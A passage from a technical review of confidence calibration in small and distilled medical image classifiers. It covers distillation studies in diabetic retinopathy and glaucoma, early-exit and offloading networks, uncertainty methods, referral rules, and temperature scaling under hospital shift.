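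In practice, a student model doesn't copy its teacher exactly. The labels also influence it, and a small network may match the teacher's confidence but not its accuracy. A teacher with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.88 is well calibrated, but a student with the same confidence and an accuracy of 0.80 is not. In the doctoral thesis *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) compares the reliability diagrams of a large teacher and its small student and concludes that distillation transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

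An overconfident teacher also passes less information to the student. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) treats the teacher's output as a mixture of a calibrated forecast and a plain label that gives the true class a probability of 1. If the label makes up half of the mixture and the training loss already gives plain labels a weight α of 0.3, their total weight is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. That leaves only 0.35 for the information distillation is meant to add.

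The researchers trained student networks from 17 teacher networks on small photographs in 100 classes. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 90% to 92% of the variation in the student's accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for 56% to 68%. Applying temperature scaling to the teacher before distillation raised the student's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points in six pairs of similar networks. The researchers did not report whether the students' own confidence became better calibrated.

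Two other studies measured the student's confidence. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher was a language model that answered multiple-choice questions with an average confidence of 74.5% and an accuracy of 44.7%. A student trained on its answers had a confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the teacher's internal layers, which was well calibrated, and used its answers to teach another student. That student had a confidence of 35.5% and an accuracy of 29.4%, a much smaller gap than the first student's.

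*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested image classifiers with mixup, a technique that trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. Students of well-calibrated teachers were also well calibrated, and the student of an overconfident teacher was better calibrated than its teacher. So a student does not have to inherit its teacher's overconfidence, although mixup may explain much of this result.

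### Two studies of diabetic retinopathy

*OrthKD* (Xu, Chen and Cao, 2026) reports some of the few calibration figures for a distilled medical classifier. The student, MobileNetV3-Large, is a network small enough for a phone, with 5.4 million weights. It learned from two teachers, EfficientNet-B3 with 12 million weights and Swin-Base, a vision transformer, with 88 million. Swin-Base graded images less accurately than both EfficientNet-B3 and the student trained without a teacher, but it correctly graded 2.6% of the images that both of those models got wrong.

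Xu and colleagues therefore trained the student to imitate the stronger teacher's probabilities and internal features, but only the weaker teacher's features. They also added a penalty that grows when the features matched to the two teachers become too similar, which pushes the student to learn something different from each.

The main measure of grading is the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which compares the network's grades with the clinicians'. It penalises an error by the square of the distance between the two grades, so confusing grades 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as confusing 0 and 1. A QWK of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers trained on EyePACS, a large American collection, and APTOS, a smaller Indian one, and tested on images held back from each.

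| Network | QWK, EyePACS | ECE, EyePACS | QWK, APTOS | ECE, APTOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base (teacher) | 0.830 | 0.005 | 0.918 | 0.038 |
| EfficientNet-B3 (teacher) | 0.876 | 0.045 | 0.941 | 0.032 |
| Student without a teacher | 0.853 | 0.037 | 0.934 | 0.030 |
| Student of EfficientNet-B3 only | 0.878 | 0.027 | 0.942 | 0.040 |
| OrthKD without the penalty | 0.883 | 0.035 | 0.950 | 0.031 |
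| OrthKD | 0.885 | 0.023 | 0.952 | 0.018 |

Ordinary distillation from one teacher improved the student's grading on both collections. It lowered the ECE on EyePACS from 0.037 to 0.027 but raised it on APTOS from 0.030 to 0.040. The student trained with the full OrthKD method had the lowest ECE of any student on both. These figures come from one training run per network, so chance may explain some of the differences. The APTOS test set is also small, with about 550 images if the researchers split both collections in the same proportions, which makes a difference of 0.01 hard to interpret.

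A less accurate network has to be less confident to be well calibrated. Low confidence is therefore not a reason to doubt Swin-Base's calibration on EyePACS, although Xu and colleagues suggest that its very low ECE there may reflect low confidence rather than good calibration. The network's weakness is its grading, which its QWK already shows.

The data split may have made all the ECEs too low. The paper does not report keeping both of a patient's eyes in the same part of the data. It also counts 5,465 APTOS images without explaining why other researchers count 3,662 labeled ones. If the extra images are altered copies, versions of the same image may be in both the training and test sets. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) shows how large the effect of overlap can be. A ResNet-50 classifier had an ECE of 0.032 when each patient's scans were kept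 together and 0.003 when the data were split by image.

On Messidor-2, a European collection that none of the networks had been trained on, the QWK was 0.507 for the student without a teacher, 0.728 for OrthKD and 0.785 for EfficientNet-B3. Xu and colleagues report no ECE for this test, arguing that the test should not depend on recalibrating the network for the new images. But measuring ECE doesn't require recalibration, and it would have shown whether the networks' confidence fell along with their accuracy.

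Manisa, Priya and Hossain (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Across Teacher Architectures for Compact Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, compared three teachers on APTOS alone. They tried each teacher with four distillation temperatures and two values of α, then repeated six of the 24 combinations with two more random starting points. The student was MobileNetV3-Small, an even smaller network with 1.52 million weights in a 5.94 MB file. The table shows the QWK of three networks.

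| Network | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student without a teacher | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.880 |
| Student of Swin-T, T = 4, α = 0.7 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.902 |
| Student of ResNet-50, T = 4, α = 0.3 | 0.867 | 0.900 | 0.903 | 0.890 |

The student distilled from Swin-T, a transformer with 18 times as many weights as the student, beat the student trained without a teacher in every run. The other results varied too much to show that one teacher, temperature or α was best. In the first run, ResNet-50 at T = 4 seemed to harm its student, but the next two runs reversed that impression. The single-run results in the OrthKD paper could be misleading in the same way.

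The students and teachers in the main comparisons still graded severe disease (grade 3) poorly, with F1 scores of at most 0.43. The test set has only 17 severe cases, so one image changes the share detected by about six percentage points. Manisa and colleagues measured speed only on a graphics processor and left on-device tests, pruning and quantization for future work. They report no calibration results.

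Their training method gives a reason to expect poor calibration. The training set has 1,434 healthy images and 154 severe ones, a ratio of about 9 to 1. To stop the networks from neglecting severe disease, the researchers showed them each grade equally often. For the teachers, they also gave errors on rare grades more weight in the loss. Each correction multiplies the odds of severe disease against no disease by about 9, so together they multiply them by about 87. If a teacher learned these altered odds exactly, it would estimate a true risk of 1% as 47%, and the student would imitate that estimate. A developer can undo a known distortion like this by subtracting a constant from the logit of each favoured grade before fitting a temperature.

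### Small networks in a glaucoma study

In *Sparse-Observation Multi-Horizon Glaucoma Progression Forecasting with Biologically Constrained Temporal Consistency*, Moradi, Cao-Xue and colleagues (2026) measured calibration in large and small networks. They used scans and vision tests from two visits to forecast whether glaucoma, which irreversibly damages the optic nerve, would worsen within two, three or four years. They tested four image networks in the same forecasting system, with data from 3,593 patients. They also tested ConvNeXt, the best of the four, with a training rule that discourages forecasts in which the risk falls over time.

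| Image network | ECE | AUC across three disease stages |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt with the extra rule | 0.045 | 0.950 to 0.965 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.050 | 0.904 to 0.950 |
| Vision transformer | 0.073 | 0.904 to 0.926 |
| MobileNet | 0.153 | 0.678 to 0.706 |
| EfficientNet | 0.304 | 0.526 to 0.555 |

Moradi and colleagues describe networks designed to save computation, such as MobileNet and EfficientNet, as substantially worse calibrated. But EfficientNet's AUC is barely above 0.5, which is chance level, so it had learned almost nothing about who would get worse. The training loss gave extra weight to the patients who worsened because there were fewer of them, and a network that learns nothing under such a loss tends to predict a risk near 0.5 for everyone. Since about 21% of the sequences of visits belonged to eyes that got worse, the gap between predicted and actual risk would be about 0.29,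 close to the reported ECE of 0.304. The ECE therefore probably reflects failed training and the weighted loss more than the network's size.

The figures for MobileNet also conflict. Its accuracy by disease stage implies an error rate of 23% to 33%, but the paper elsewhere gives 10% for all patients.

The ranking differs in other studies. In the brain MRI study, with each patient's scans kept together, the ECE was 0.038 for MobileNetV2, 0.032 for EfficientNet-B0 and 0.032 for the larger ResNet-50. In the OrthKD study, the MobileNet student trained without a teacher had a lower ECE than the larger EfficientNet teacher on both collections.

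Comparing architectures can help a hospital choose among the networks tested, and these results favor ConvNeXt for forecasting glaucoma. They don't show how compression affects confidence, because MobileNet was not made by compressing ConvNeXt. The two networks also started from different weights, and the training recipe may have suited one better than the other. To isolate the effect of distillation, a study would need to compare the same small network trained with and without a teacher, on the same patients and over several runs. Xu and colleagues compared a small network with and without a teacher, and Manisa and colleagues also repeated runs for some of their student networks, but neither group repeated a calibration measurement.

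## Urine cells: letting confidence decide what the device does

A compressed network is smaller but still does the same amount of work on every image, whereas a multi-exit network can do less work on easy ones. It has extra classifiers, called exits or side branches, at several points between its layers, and each exit produces a label and a confidence score. If the score is above a set threshold, the device returns that label and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise the image continues to the next exit. The confidence score therefore controls how much computation an image gets, before any clinician sees it.

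*A Calibrated Multiexit Neural Network for Detecting Urothelial Cancer Cells* (Lilli, Giarnieri and Scardapane, 2021) applies this design to urine cytology, in which a pathologist searches a urine sample under the microscope for cancer cells shed from the lining of the bladder and urinary tract. The work is slow, and experts often disagree. For the study, an expert selected 274 images of normal cells and 416 of abnormal ones from the archived slides of 60 patients at a hospital in Rome. The images exclude areas with a lot of blood, debris or inflammation, so the task is easier than routine work.

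They used VGG-16, an older network with five blocks of layers. They added an exit after each block, kept the original output as a sixth, and trained a final layer to combine the six outputs into one.

### Focal loss and the results

Lilli and colleagues trained some versions with the usual cross-entropy loss and others with the focal loss:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln(p)

Here p is the probability the network gives to the true class, and γ is a number the developer chooses. When γ is 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. When γ is 2, a cell with p = 0.60 contributes about 640 times as much to the loss as a cell with p = 0.95, compared with 10 times as much under cross-entropy. Pushing p from 0.95 closer to 1, a common cause of overconfidence, therefore reduces the loss very little. After training, the researchers also fitted a temperature to the combined output.

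| Network | Loss | Accuracy | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exit | Cross-entropy | 86.60% | 4.77% | 1.28% |
| One exit | Focal | 87.07% | 1.50% | 1.11% |
| Multi-exit | Cross-entropy | 89.13% | 3.23% | 2.30% |
| Multi-exit | Focal | 89.90% | 8.99% | 1.43% |

The extra exits raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points, or about 25 of the 872 test images, but did not improve calibration. The ordinary network with focal loss and temperature scaling had the lowest ECE, and the multi-exit network with focal loss was the worst calibrated until the researchers fitted a temperature. On blood-cell images, adding exits to a network trained with cross-entropy roughly doubled its ECE.

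The test may also have been too easy, because pieces of images from one patient may be in both the training and test sets. Lilli and colleagues state that they kept each patient's images together when they divided the data. But their three sets contain 2,616, 872 and 872 pieces, which is exactly 60%, 20% and 20%, and groups of whole patients would be unlikely to divide so evenly. The total of 4,360 pieces also doesn't match their description, since cutting 690 images into four gives 2,760.

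The paper reports no saving in computation, because the final layer needs all six outputs and so every image passes through every layer. The exits are meant to improve accuracy on a small dataset.

### What stopping early saves

In *Adaptive AI*, Crupi, Lamberti and colleagues (2026) measured the saving on a chip that draws about 0.09 watts. They added three exits to MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, and tested it on everyday photographs in 100 classes. An image that leaves at the first exit needs 11% of the full network's operations, and one that leaves at the second or third needs 30% or 55%.

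| | Full network | With early exits | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per image | 313 million | 185 million | 41% |
| Time per image | 49 ms | 35 ms | 29% |
| Energy per image | 2.1 mJ | 1.6 mJ | 24% |

Accuracy fell by about one percentage point from 80.5%. The energy saving was little more than half the saving in operations, so counting operations would have overstated the gain in battery life. Early exits save no storage, because the device still has to hold every layer, and the new exits added 4% to the number of weights.

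### When a hard cell leaves early

Suppose the first exit of such a network examines 1,000 urine cells and the threshold for stopping is 0.90. The overconfident exit gives 600 cells a confidence of 0.95 but classifies only 80% of them correctly, so 120 cells get a wrong final answer. Deeper layers that classify 90% of the 600 correctly would have made only 60 errors, but the cells never reach them.

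Temperature scaling can reduce errors here because it changes which exit supplies the answer, whereas in an ordinary classifier it can't correct a label. A temperature of about 2.1 lowers the first exit's confidence from 0.95 to 0.80, which matches its accuracy. All 600 cells then continue to the deeper layers, and the errors fall from 120 to 60, but the early exit no longer saves any computation.

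In a two-class task, a developer could get the same result by leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99. But each exit would need its own threshold. Crupi and colleagues apply one threshold to all four exits, which makes sense only if a confidence of 0.90 is about equally reliable at each. When Lilli and colleagues examined their exits separately, the first ones were the least accurate and also poorly calibrated. Temperature scaling made the calibration of the exits much more even. (The paper says that it evened out their accuracy too, which dividing an exit's logits by one number cannot do.)

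### Sending uncertain images to a remote model

The deeper layers can run on a remote server instead of the device. In Pacheco, Couto and Simeone (2020), *Calibration-Aided Edge Inference Offloading via Adaptive Model Partitioning of Deep Neural Networks*, the device runs the first layer of a network and one exit, and the server runs the rest whenever the exit's confidence is too low. The confidence threshold is then also an accuracy target. If the device keeps only answers with a calibrated confidence above 0.85, at least 85% of them should be right.

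The researchers tested this on small photographs in ten classes. They divided 7,000 test images into batches of 512 and counted the batches in which the device's own answers fell short of the target. This never happened with a calibrated exit for targets below 0.875, but with an ordinary exit it happened in about 40% of batches at that level. These rates are rough because the test images fill only 13 batches. Adding a second exit on the device helped the calibrated network but made the ordinary one miss its targets more often, because overconfident answers could also exit there.

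Pacheco and colleagues then added a deadline and counted a batch as a failure if it was late or if its overall accuracy, including the server's answers, was below the target. At a target of 0.85, the ordinary network failed in at least 70% of batches however long the deadline, while the calibrated network's failure rate fell to about 10%. At a target of 0.75, the ordinary network sometimes did better, because both networks were accurate enough and the ordinary one was faster, as it sent fewer images to the server. A later, larger study by Pacheco, Couto and Simeone (2023), *On the impact of deep neural network calibration on adaptive edge offloading*, found that early-exit networks were often overconfident across several image collections and network designs.

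*EdgeBoost* (Said and Landsiedel, 2025) uses two separate models instead of one divided network. A small model on the device classifies each image first, and a large remote model classifies it again if the gap between the small model's two highest probabilities is too narrow. Calibrating the small model raised the accuracy of the whole system by up to 8 percentage points on photographs of cars, 6 on small photographs in 100 classes and 1.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

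Much of that gain comes from sending more images to the remote model. Said and Landsiedel compare the calibrated and uncalibrated models at the same threshold, which an overconfident model clears more often. The effect is clearest in their test without a remote model, in which the device gives no answer when it is unsure. The figures below are for the 100-class photographs at a threshold of 0.3.

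| Model | Images without an answer | Accuracy on the rest | Wrong answers per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 11% | 78% | 20 |
| Calibrated | 25% | 86% | 11 |

The calibrated model withheld answers on 14 more images in every 100, and about nine of those answers would have been wrong. An uncalibrated model with a higher threshold might have withheld many of the same answers. On ImageNet, EdgeBoost's accuracy ranged from 0.4 points worse to 1.7 points better than that of an uncalibrated rule that sent the same share of photographs to the remote model. The small models were already fairly well calibrated on ImageNet, so there was less to gain there. The main benefit of calibration is that a developer can choose the threshold knowing what it means.

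To match the remote model's accuracy, the device had to send it 45% of the 100-class photographs, 73% of the ImageNet images and 80% of the car images. At 73%, the average time per image was 124 milliseconds, compared with 148 for sending everything. These averages are calculated from published processing times and an assumed 50-millisecond connection. The device spends 15.8 milliseconds on every image first, so if it sends more than 89% of them to the remote model, using the small model takes longer on average than skipping it.

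### Calibrated exits can still waste effort

Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, dispute the assumption that better calibration makes early exits work better. Some images are so hard that no exit will classify them correctly. A calibrated network has low confidence in such an image at each exit, so it runs every layer and still gets the answer wrong. When the researchers deliberately made one network overconfident, it balanced accuracy and computation better than the calibrated version.

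They therefore train a small extra network at each exit to predict whether stopping there is right. Stopping is right if the current answer is correct or if no later exit would be correct either. With computation limited to a quarter of the full amount, one network was 71.4% accurate as trained, 71.9% after temperature scaling and 73.3% with the extra networks' stopping score. The stopping score had an ECE of 0.15, compared with 0.02 for the calibrated confidence.

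That trade makes sense for sorting holiday photos on a phone. In a clinic, a specialist most needs to see the hopeless images, and those can have high stopping scores. A medical device could use the score to save battery, but it would need a separate calibrated probability to decide what happens to the patient.

*SQUAD* (2026) also treats unreliable confidence as a weakness of exit thresholds, and uses a quorum of exits instead of a single exit's score.

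### What an uncertainty estimate costs

All these rules depend on how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Several methods are meant to improve on a single confidence score. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network many times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and averages the answers. If the answers vary widely, the network is uncertain. An ensemble averages and compares the answers of several separately trained networks instead, all of which the device must store.

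Güneş (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models*, timed these methods on an Apple computer, using a small network with about 466,000 weights.

| Method | Runs per image | Networks stored | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 1 | 1 | 2.1 ms |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 2.2 ms |
| UQ-Mamba | 1 | 1 | 2.3 ms |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 10.5 ms |
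| Dropout, 30 runs | 30 | 1 | 63 ms |

For one X-ray, 63 milliseconds is no obstacle. For a microscope slide with 30,000 patches, the same method turns one minute of computing into 31. On the low-power chip that Crupi and colleagues used, 30 runs of the full network would take about 1.5 seconds per image. (If dropout affects only the last layers, a device can run the earlier layers once and repeat only the end.)

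UQ-Mamba, Güneş's own design, tries to get an uncertainty estimate from one run. It is based on Mamba, a type of network that reads an image as a sequence of small squares and updates a running summary h after each one:

h_new = A × h_old + B × x

Here x is the current square, and A and B are learned weights. Güneş gives each entry of A a learned variance to represent uncertainty about its value, and uses a formula to estimate how much uncertainty this adds to the result. Güneş calls the formula a heuristic because it ignores how the variance builds up from step to step. A separate learned term is meant to capture noise in the image. The whole model takes up 1.8 MB at 32 bits.

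On small CT images of 11 organs, UQ-Mamba was 89.7% accurate with an ECE of 0.022. ResNet-50, which has 50 times as many weights, was 90.1% accurate with an ECE of 0.071. But Güneş trained only UQ-Mamba with a loss that discourages miscalibration. Switching off the variances in A changed the ECE only from 0.0301 to 0.0307, while the ECE ranged from 0.010 to 0.033 across training runs. UQ-Mamba's good calibration therefore probably comes from the loss or the small network, not from the new uncertainty estimate.

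The estimate also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is what a device needs it to do. On photographs of skin lesions, UQ-Mamba's plain confidence did this with an AUC of 0.71. The estimate based on the variances in A had an AUC of 0.37, which is worse than chance, and the image-noise term had an AUC of exactly 0.50. The variances were more useful for recognising images of an entirely different kind. They distinguished skin photographs from the CT scans the model was trained on with an AUC of 0.98, against 0.78 for confidence, although confidence did better with tissue patches.

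Dropout improved calibration little for the extra computation it needed, lowering the ECE of ResNet-18 on the organ images from 0.064 to 0.061. Temperature scaling needed almost no extra computation and halved ResNet-18's ECE on the skin lesions, from 0.119 to 0.059, but it raised that of EfficientNet-B0, another small network, from 0.043 to 0.064. On this evidence, a developer with a small device should start with plain confidence and a fitted temperature, and check on separate images that the temperature helped.

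### Referring cases to a clinician

If a device refers its least confident cases to a clinician, its remaining answers become more accurate, but its coverage (the share of cases it answers itself) falls.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues published an example, *MedJev*, in November 2026. MedJev chooses among listed answers to a question about a medical image. It was right on 62.33% of all 36,286 test cases and on 92.67% of the 14.4% in which it was most confident. For every 1,000 cases, that works out as follows.

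| | Device answers everything | Device answers the most confident 14.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the device answers | 1,000 | 144 |
| Wrong answers from the device | 377 | 11 |
| Cases referred | 0 | 856 |
| Referred cases the model would have got right | 0 | 490 |

The device's wrong answers fall from 377 to 11, but a clinician has to read 856 cases, more than half of which the model would have got right. If a specialist is right 90% of the time on any case and isn't influenced by the model's answer, the device and specialist together make just under 100 errors, compared with 100 for the specialist alone. The benefit is therefore almost entirely a smaller workload, with the specialist reading one in seven fewer cases.

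These results are weak evidence of how MedJev would perform on a bedside scanner, because about 92% of the test cases are questions about figures from medical journals. MedJev also has 3.55 billion weights, which take up about 7 GB even at 16 bits each, and Zhang and colleagues timed it on a data-centre graphics card.

How much a device can handle alone depends heavily on the task. On the organ images, UQ-Mamba's error rate fell from 10.3% to below 1% when it answered only the half it was most confident about. On the skin lesions, with at most 10% of answers wrong, UQ-Mamba could answer 31% of cases, EfficientNet-B0 35% and ResNet-18 24%. Güneş calculated these shares on the test images, so a threshold fixed beforehand would probably do somewhat worse.

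### When no specialist is near

The calculation changes if the specialist is a day's journey away. Suppose only 200 of the 856 referred patients can make the trip, and the other 656 go home without an answer. If the device answered them anyway, it would be right for about 375 and wrong for about 281. Whether that is better than no answer depends on how much each error harms the patient, so accuracy alone is not enough to decide.

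A calibrated probability of disease is still useful for these patients, because a clinic can use it to choose who travels first. Suppose a device refers every case with a confidence below 0.90, and three patients have cancer risks of 12%, 45% and 89%. The device's confidence in their labels is 0.88, 0.55 and 0.89, so it refers all three. If the clinic sent patients in order of lowest confidence, the patient with a 45% risk would go first and the patient with an 89% risk would go last. Ranking by risk would send the patient with an 89% risk first.

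A single confidence threshold can also send home patients who should have a biopsy. If the clinic would biopsy anyone with a risk above 5%, a "benign" answer is safe to act on only when its confidence is at least 0.95. The rule above would let the device clear a patient at a confidence of 0.93, even though that patient's risk is 7%. A "malignant" answer needs no such minimum, because even at a confidence of 0.55 the risk is 55%, far above the biopsy threshold. The clinic should therefore base its referral rule on the probability of disease rather than on confidence.

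## Slides and X-rays from another hospital

A referral rule depends on the classifier's confidence scores being reliable at the clinic that uses it. Hospitals stain slides differently, use different scanners and treat different patients. Researchers use the term "shift" for any difference between the images or patients used to build a model and those it is later used on. A shift can lower a classifier's accuracy while its confidence stays high.

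### Lymph-node slides from a hospital the model has never seen

*Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (Zheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier meant to stay calibrated after such a shift. It decides whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer. Its first stage is Phikon, a vision transformer pretrained on about 40 million tissue images. Zheng and colleagues kept Phikon's weights unchanged and used it only to turn each patch into 768 numbers, called features, which they then reduced to 512.

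The second stage is a Gaussian process, which compares patches by the distance d between their features:

similarity = exp(−d² / (2 × l²))

Here l is the typical distance between two training patches. Patches that far apart have a similarity of 0.61, and patches twice as far apart have 0.14. Each patch has a hidden score f, and sigmoid(f) is its probability of cancer. The method first assumes that the scores follow a bell curve centered on zero and that similar patches have similar scores. The training labels then narrow the range of plausible scores.

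A new patch has many plausible scores, and the classifier converts each one to a probability and averages the results. If scores of 1 and 5 are equally plausible, their probabilities of 0.73 and 0.99 average to 0.86, while the middle score of 3 would give 0.95. A patch unlike any in the training set has scores spread widely around zero, so its average probability stays close to 0.5. An ordinary network uses only one score per patch, so it can give an unfamiliar patch a probability near 0 or 1.

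An exact calculation needs the similarity of every pair of training patches, which would take up 550 GB for the smaller of the two training sets. Zheng and colleagues approximated it with 200 reference patches. They then used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, to draw 1,000 plausible sets of scores. Their main baseline was a variational Gaussian process, which is faster because it replaces the true range of scores with a fitted bell curve. That curve can be too narrow, which makes the classifier overconfident.

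The tests used two public collections. PCam has 32,768 test patches. CAMELYON17-WILDS has training patches from three hospitals and about 85,000 test patches from a different hospital.

| Classifier | Input | ECE, PCam | ECE, new hospital | AUC, new hospital | Cancer patches missed, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Gaussian process | Phikon features | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.992 | 3.1% |
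| Variational Gaussian process | Phikon features | 0.087 | 0.173 | 0.994 | 30.4% |
| Two-layer network | Phikon features | 0.116 | 0.189 | 0.956 | 37.7% |
| U-Net | Pixels | 0.059 | 0.092 | 0.893 | 21.7% |
| Small vision transformer | Pixels | 0.191 | 0.387 | 0.651 | 79.8% |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction in ECE of "up to 88%". This is the drop from the variational baseline's 0.173 to 0.021 at the new hospital. The reduction is 78% against the U-Net, the best-calibrated ordinary network, and 44% against the variational baseline on PCam.

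The variational baseline ranked patches from the new hospital almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994, yet it missed 30.4% of the cancers. Its accuracy was 84.8%, so if half of the test patches contain cancer, the misses account for all of its errors. Its scores had therefore shifted toward "no cancer" as a group, and adding a constant to every logit, as in the mammogram example, would probably have corrected most of the errors. Zheng and colleagues don't describe this correction, or temperature scaling, for any baseline. However, fitting the constant would require labelled patches from the new hospital, and the sampled Gaussian process did well without them.

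It is less clear that the sampling caused the improvement. In a preliminary test on 50,000 PCam patches, increasing the reference patches from 100 to 500 made the approximation more exact but worsened calibration, raising the ECE from 0.045 to 0.053. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their method and the variational one differ in other ways, and that they trained each ordinary network only once.

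A much simpler classifier was about as well calibrated on PCam. Liu and Hassanpour (2026), in *SCALE*, fitted a linear classifier (a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid) to Phikon's features and measured an ECE of 0.042, slightly below the Gaussian process's 0.049. It ranked the patches less well, with an AUC of 0.942 against 0.980. Liu and Hassanpour did not test it on data from the new hospital, where the Gaussian process had its largest advantage.

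### Whether it would fit on a microscope computer

The sampling took about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics card with 80 GB of memory. A developer does this only once, before release. The device then stores the 200 reference patches, the 1,000 sets of scores and the table that reduces 768 features to 512. Based on the sizes in the paper, these take up about 3 MB at 32 bits per value, and each new patch needs fewer than a million multiplications.

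Phikon accounts for nearly all of the computation. *Multi-Teacher Contrastive Distillation for Edge-Efficient Pathology Foundation Models* (Lenz, Heide and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pathology network of the same type has 86.6 million weights and needs 17.6 billion operations per patch. The weights take up 346 MB at 32 bits, and the network needs thousands of times more computation than the Gaussian process. *A small HER2 reader for routine H&E slides* (2026) describes a program, already working in a pathology platform, that estimates from an ordinary stained slide whether a breast tumour has the protein HER2. Its five classifiers share one set of features and likewise add little to the computation, less than 0.1%.

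A Jetson board could probably run Phikon, which needs about a ninth as many operations per patch as Virchow2. If run time were proportional to the number of operations, Phikon would take about three minutes per slide, compared with the half hour that Cai and colleagues measured for Virchow2.

In *DistillPath*, Kaspar, Ignatov and Boeva (2026) distilled a smaller feature extractor, with 22 million weights, that ran more than 25 times faster than Virchow2. Part of its training preserves the relative distances between patches, which a Gaussian process uses. Lenz and colleagues trained an extractor with 4.7 million weights that ran 12.9 times faster on a Raspberry Pi 5 than a network of Phikon's type. When they moved their slide classifiers from one patient collection to another, the average AUC over 23 tasks fell by 6.1 points with this small extractor and by 5.0 with Virchow2.

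Neither study measures calibration. Replacing Phikon with one of these networks, or converting it to INT8, would change the distances between patches, so a developer would have to rerun the sampling on the new features and test the scores again. Zheng and colleagues also tested only single patches, so their results don't show how reliable a diagnosis for a whole slide or patient would be.

### Chest X-rays from Stanford to MIMIC

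Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested whether a temperature fitted at one hospital works at another. They trained two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around it), using 191,027 chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. They then tested the networks on 1,835 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system.

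The AUC fell by 7.3 to 12.5 percentage points. DenseNet's AUC for pneumothorax fell the most, from 0.935 to 0.810. ResNet did worse than DenseNet on this condition in the CheXpert images (0.914) but better in the new images (0.836). The CheXpert figures are uncertain because they come from only 202 images. If the 3.5% rate of pneumothorax that the paper gives for CheXpert refers to those images, seven of them showed the condition. The researchers also used the same 202 images to choose the best version of each network, which tends to inflate both the CheXpert results and the drop.

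Zhang and colleagues fitted one temperature per network and condition on those 202 images, then applied these temperatures unchanged to the MIMIC X-rays. The ECE hardly changed, but the average confidence of the wrong answers rose in all four settings. They conclude that temperature scaling fitted on the home hospital's data makes errors more dangerous.

| Network and condition | Temperature | ECE before and after | Confidence on errors before and after | Confidence expected from the formula |
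|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.022 to 0.028 | 0.833 to 0.864 | 0.880 |
| ResNet, effusion | 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.181 | 0.721 to 0.764 | 0.781 |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.049 to 0.046 | 0.791 to 0.819 | 0.835 |
| DenseNet, effusion | 0.764 | 0.100 to 0.105 | 0.702 to 0.741 | 0.754 |

Confidence on errors rises because all four temperatures are below 1, which makes every answer more confident, whether right or wrong. The labels don't change, so the wrong answers are the same images before and after scaling. The last column shows what the formula gives for a single answer that starts at the average confidence. The measured values are slightly lower because the errors are spread around that average, and those already close to 0.5 or 1 change less.

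Confidence on errors is a poor test of calibration because correcting a network that really is underconfident raises the confidence of its errors too. A temperature of 1,000 would do best on this measure, since it would bring every score down to about 0.5, but nobody could use the scores.

The temperatures did not suit the second hospital's images. Almost by definition, a temperature improves the fit on the images used to choose it. On the MIMIC images, however, the ECE got worse in two settings, stayed the same in one and improved by only 0.003 in the other. The Brier score did not improve in any of them.

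One likely cause is the difference in the rate of pneumothorax, which was 3.5% in CheXpert and 5.9% in MIMIC. Suppose ResNet gives a patient a raw risk of 3%, and the temperature of 0.805 correctly lowers it to 1.3% for the home hospital. If sick and healthy patients look the same in both places, the higher rate of disease multiplies the odds by 1.73. The correct risk at the second hospital is then 2.3%, which is closer to the raw 3% than to 1.3%. Correcting for the rate of disease again takes a constant rather than a temperature.

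The small sample may also have produced poor temperatures, even for the Stanford data. Fitting a new temperature on some of the MIMIC images would have helped separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this.

Before scaling, ResNet's ECE for pneumothorax fell from 0.080 at its home hospital to 0.022 on MIMIC, but its ECE for effusion rose from 0.100 to 0.181. The average of the two rose only from 0.090 to 0.102, which obscures both changes. Labelling may have contributed to the effusion result, because the researchers counted uncertain labels as disease during training but left uncertain images out of the MIMIC test.

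Images that seem simple can be further from the training data than complicated ones. On the 149 MIMIC images that showed no condition other than the two under study, calibration was worse in most settings than on the rest. Most of the sick patients in CheXpert had several conditions, so an X-ray showing only one was unusual for these networks.

Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM heat maps to look for the cause of DenseNet's drop on pneumothorax. The maps centred on the upper right lung in 15 of the network's 18 confident correct detections and in all eight of its confident false alarms. The researchers suggest that many Stanford patients developed a pneumothorax after doctors inserted a catheter on the right side, so the network learned the location as well as the disease. The evidence is only a few dozen maps. If the explanation is right, no temperature can help, because the network would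 give the same high score to a real case and a false alarm.

### Fitting a temperature without images from the new hospital

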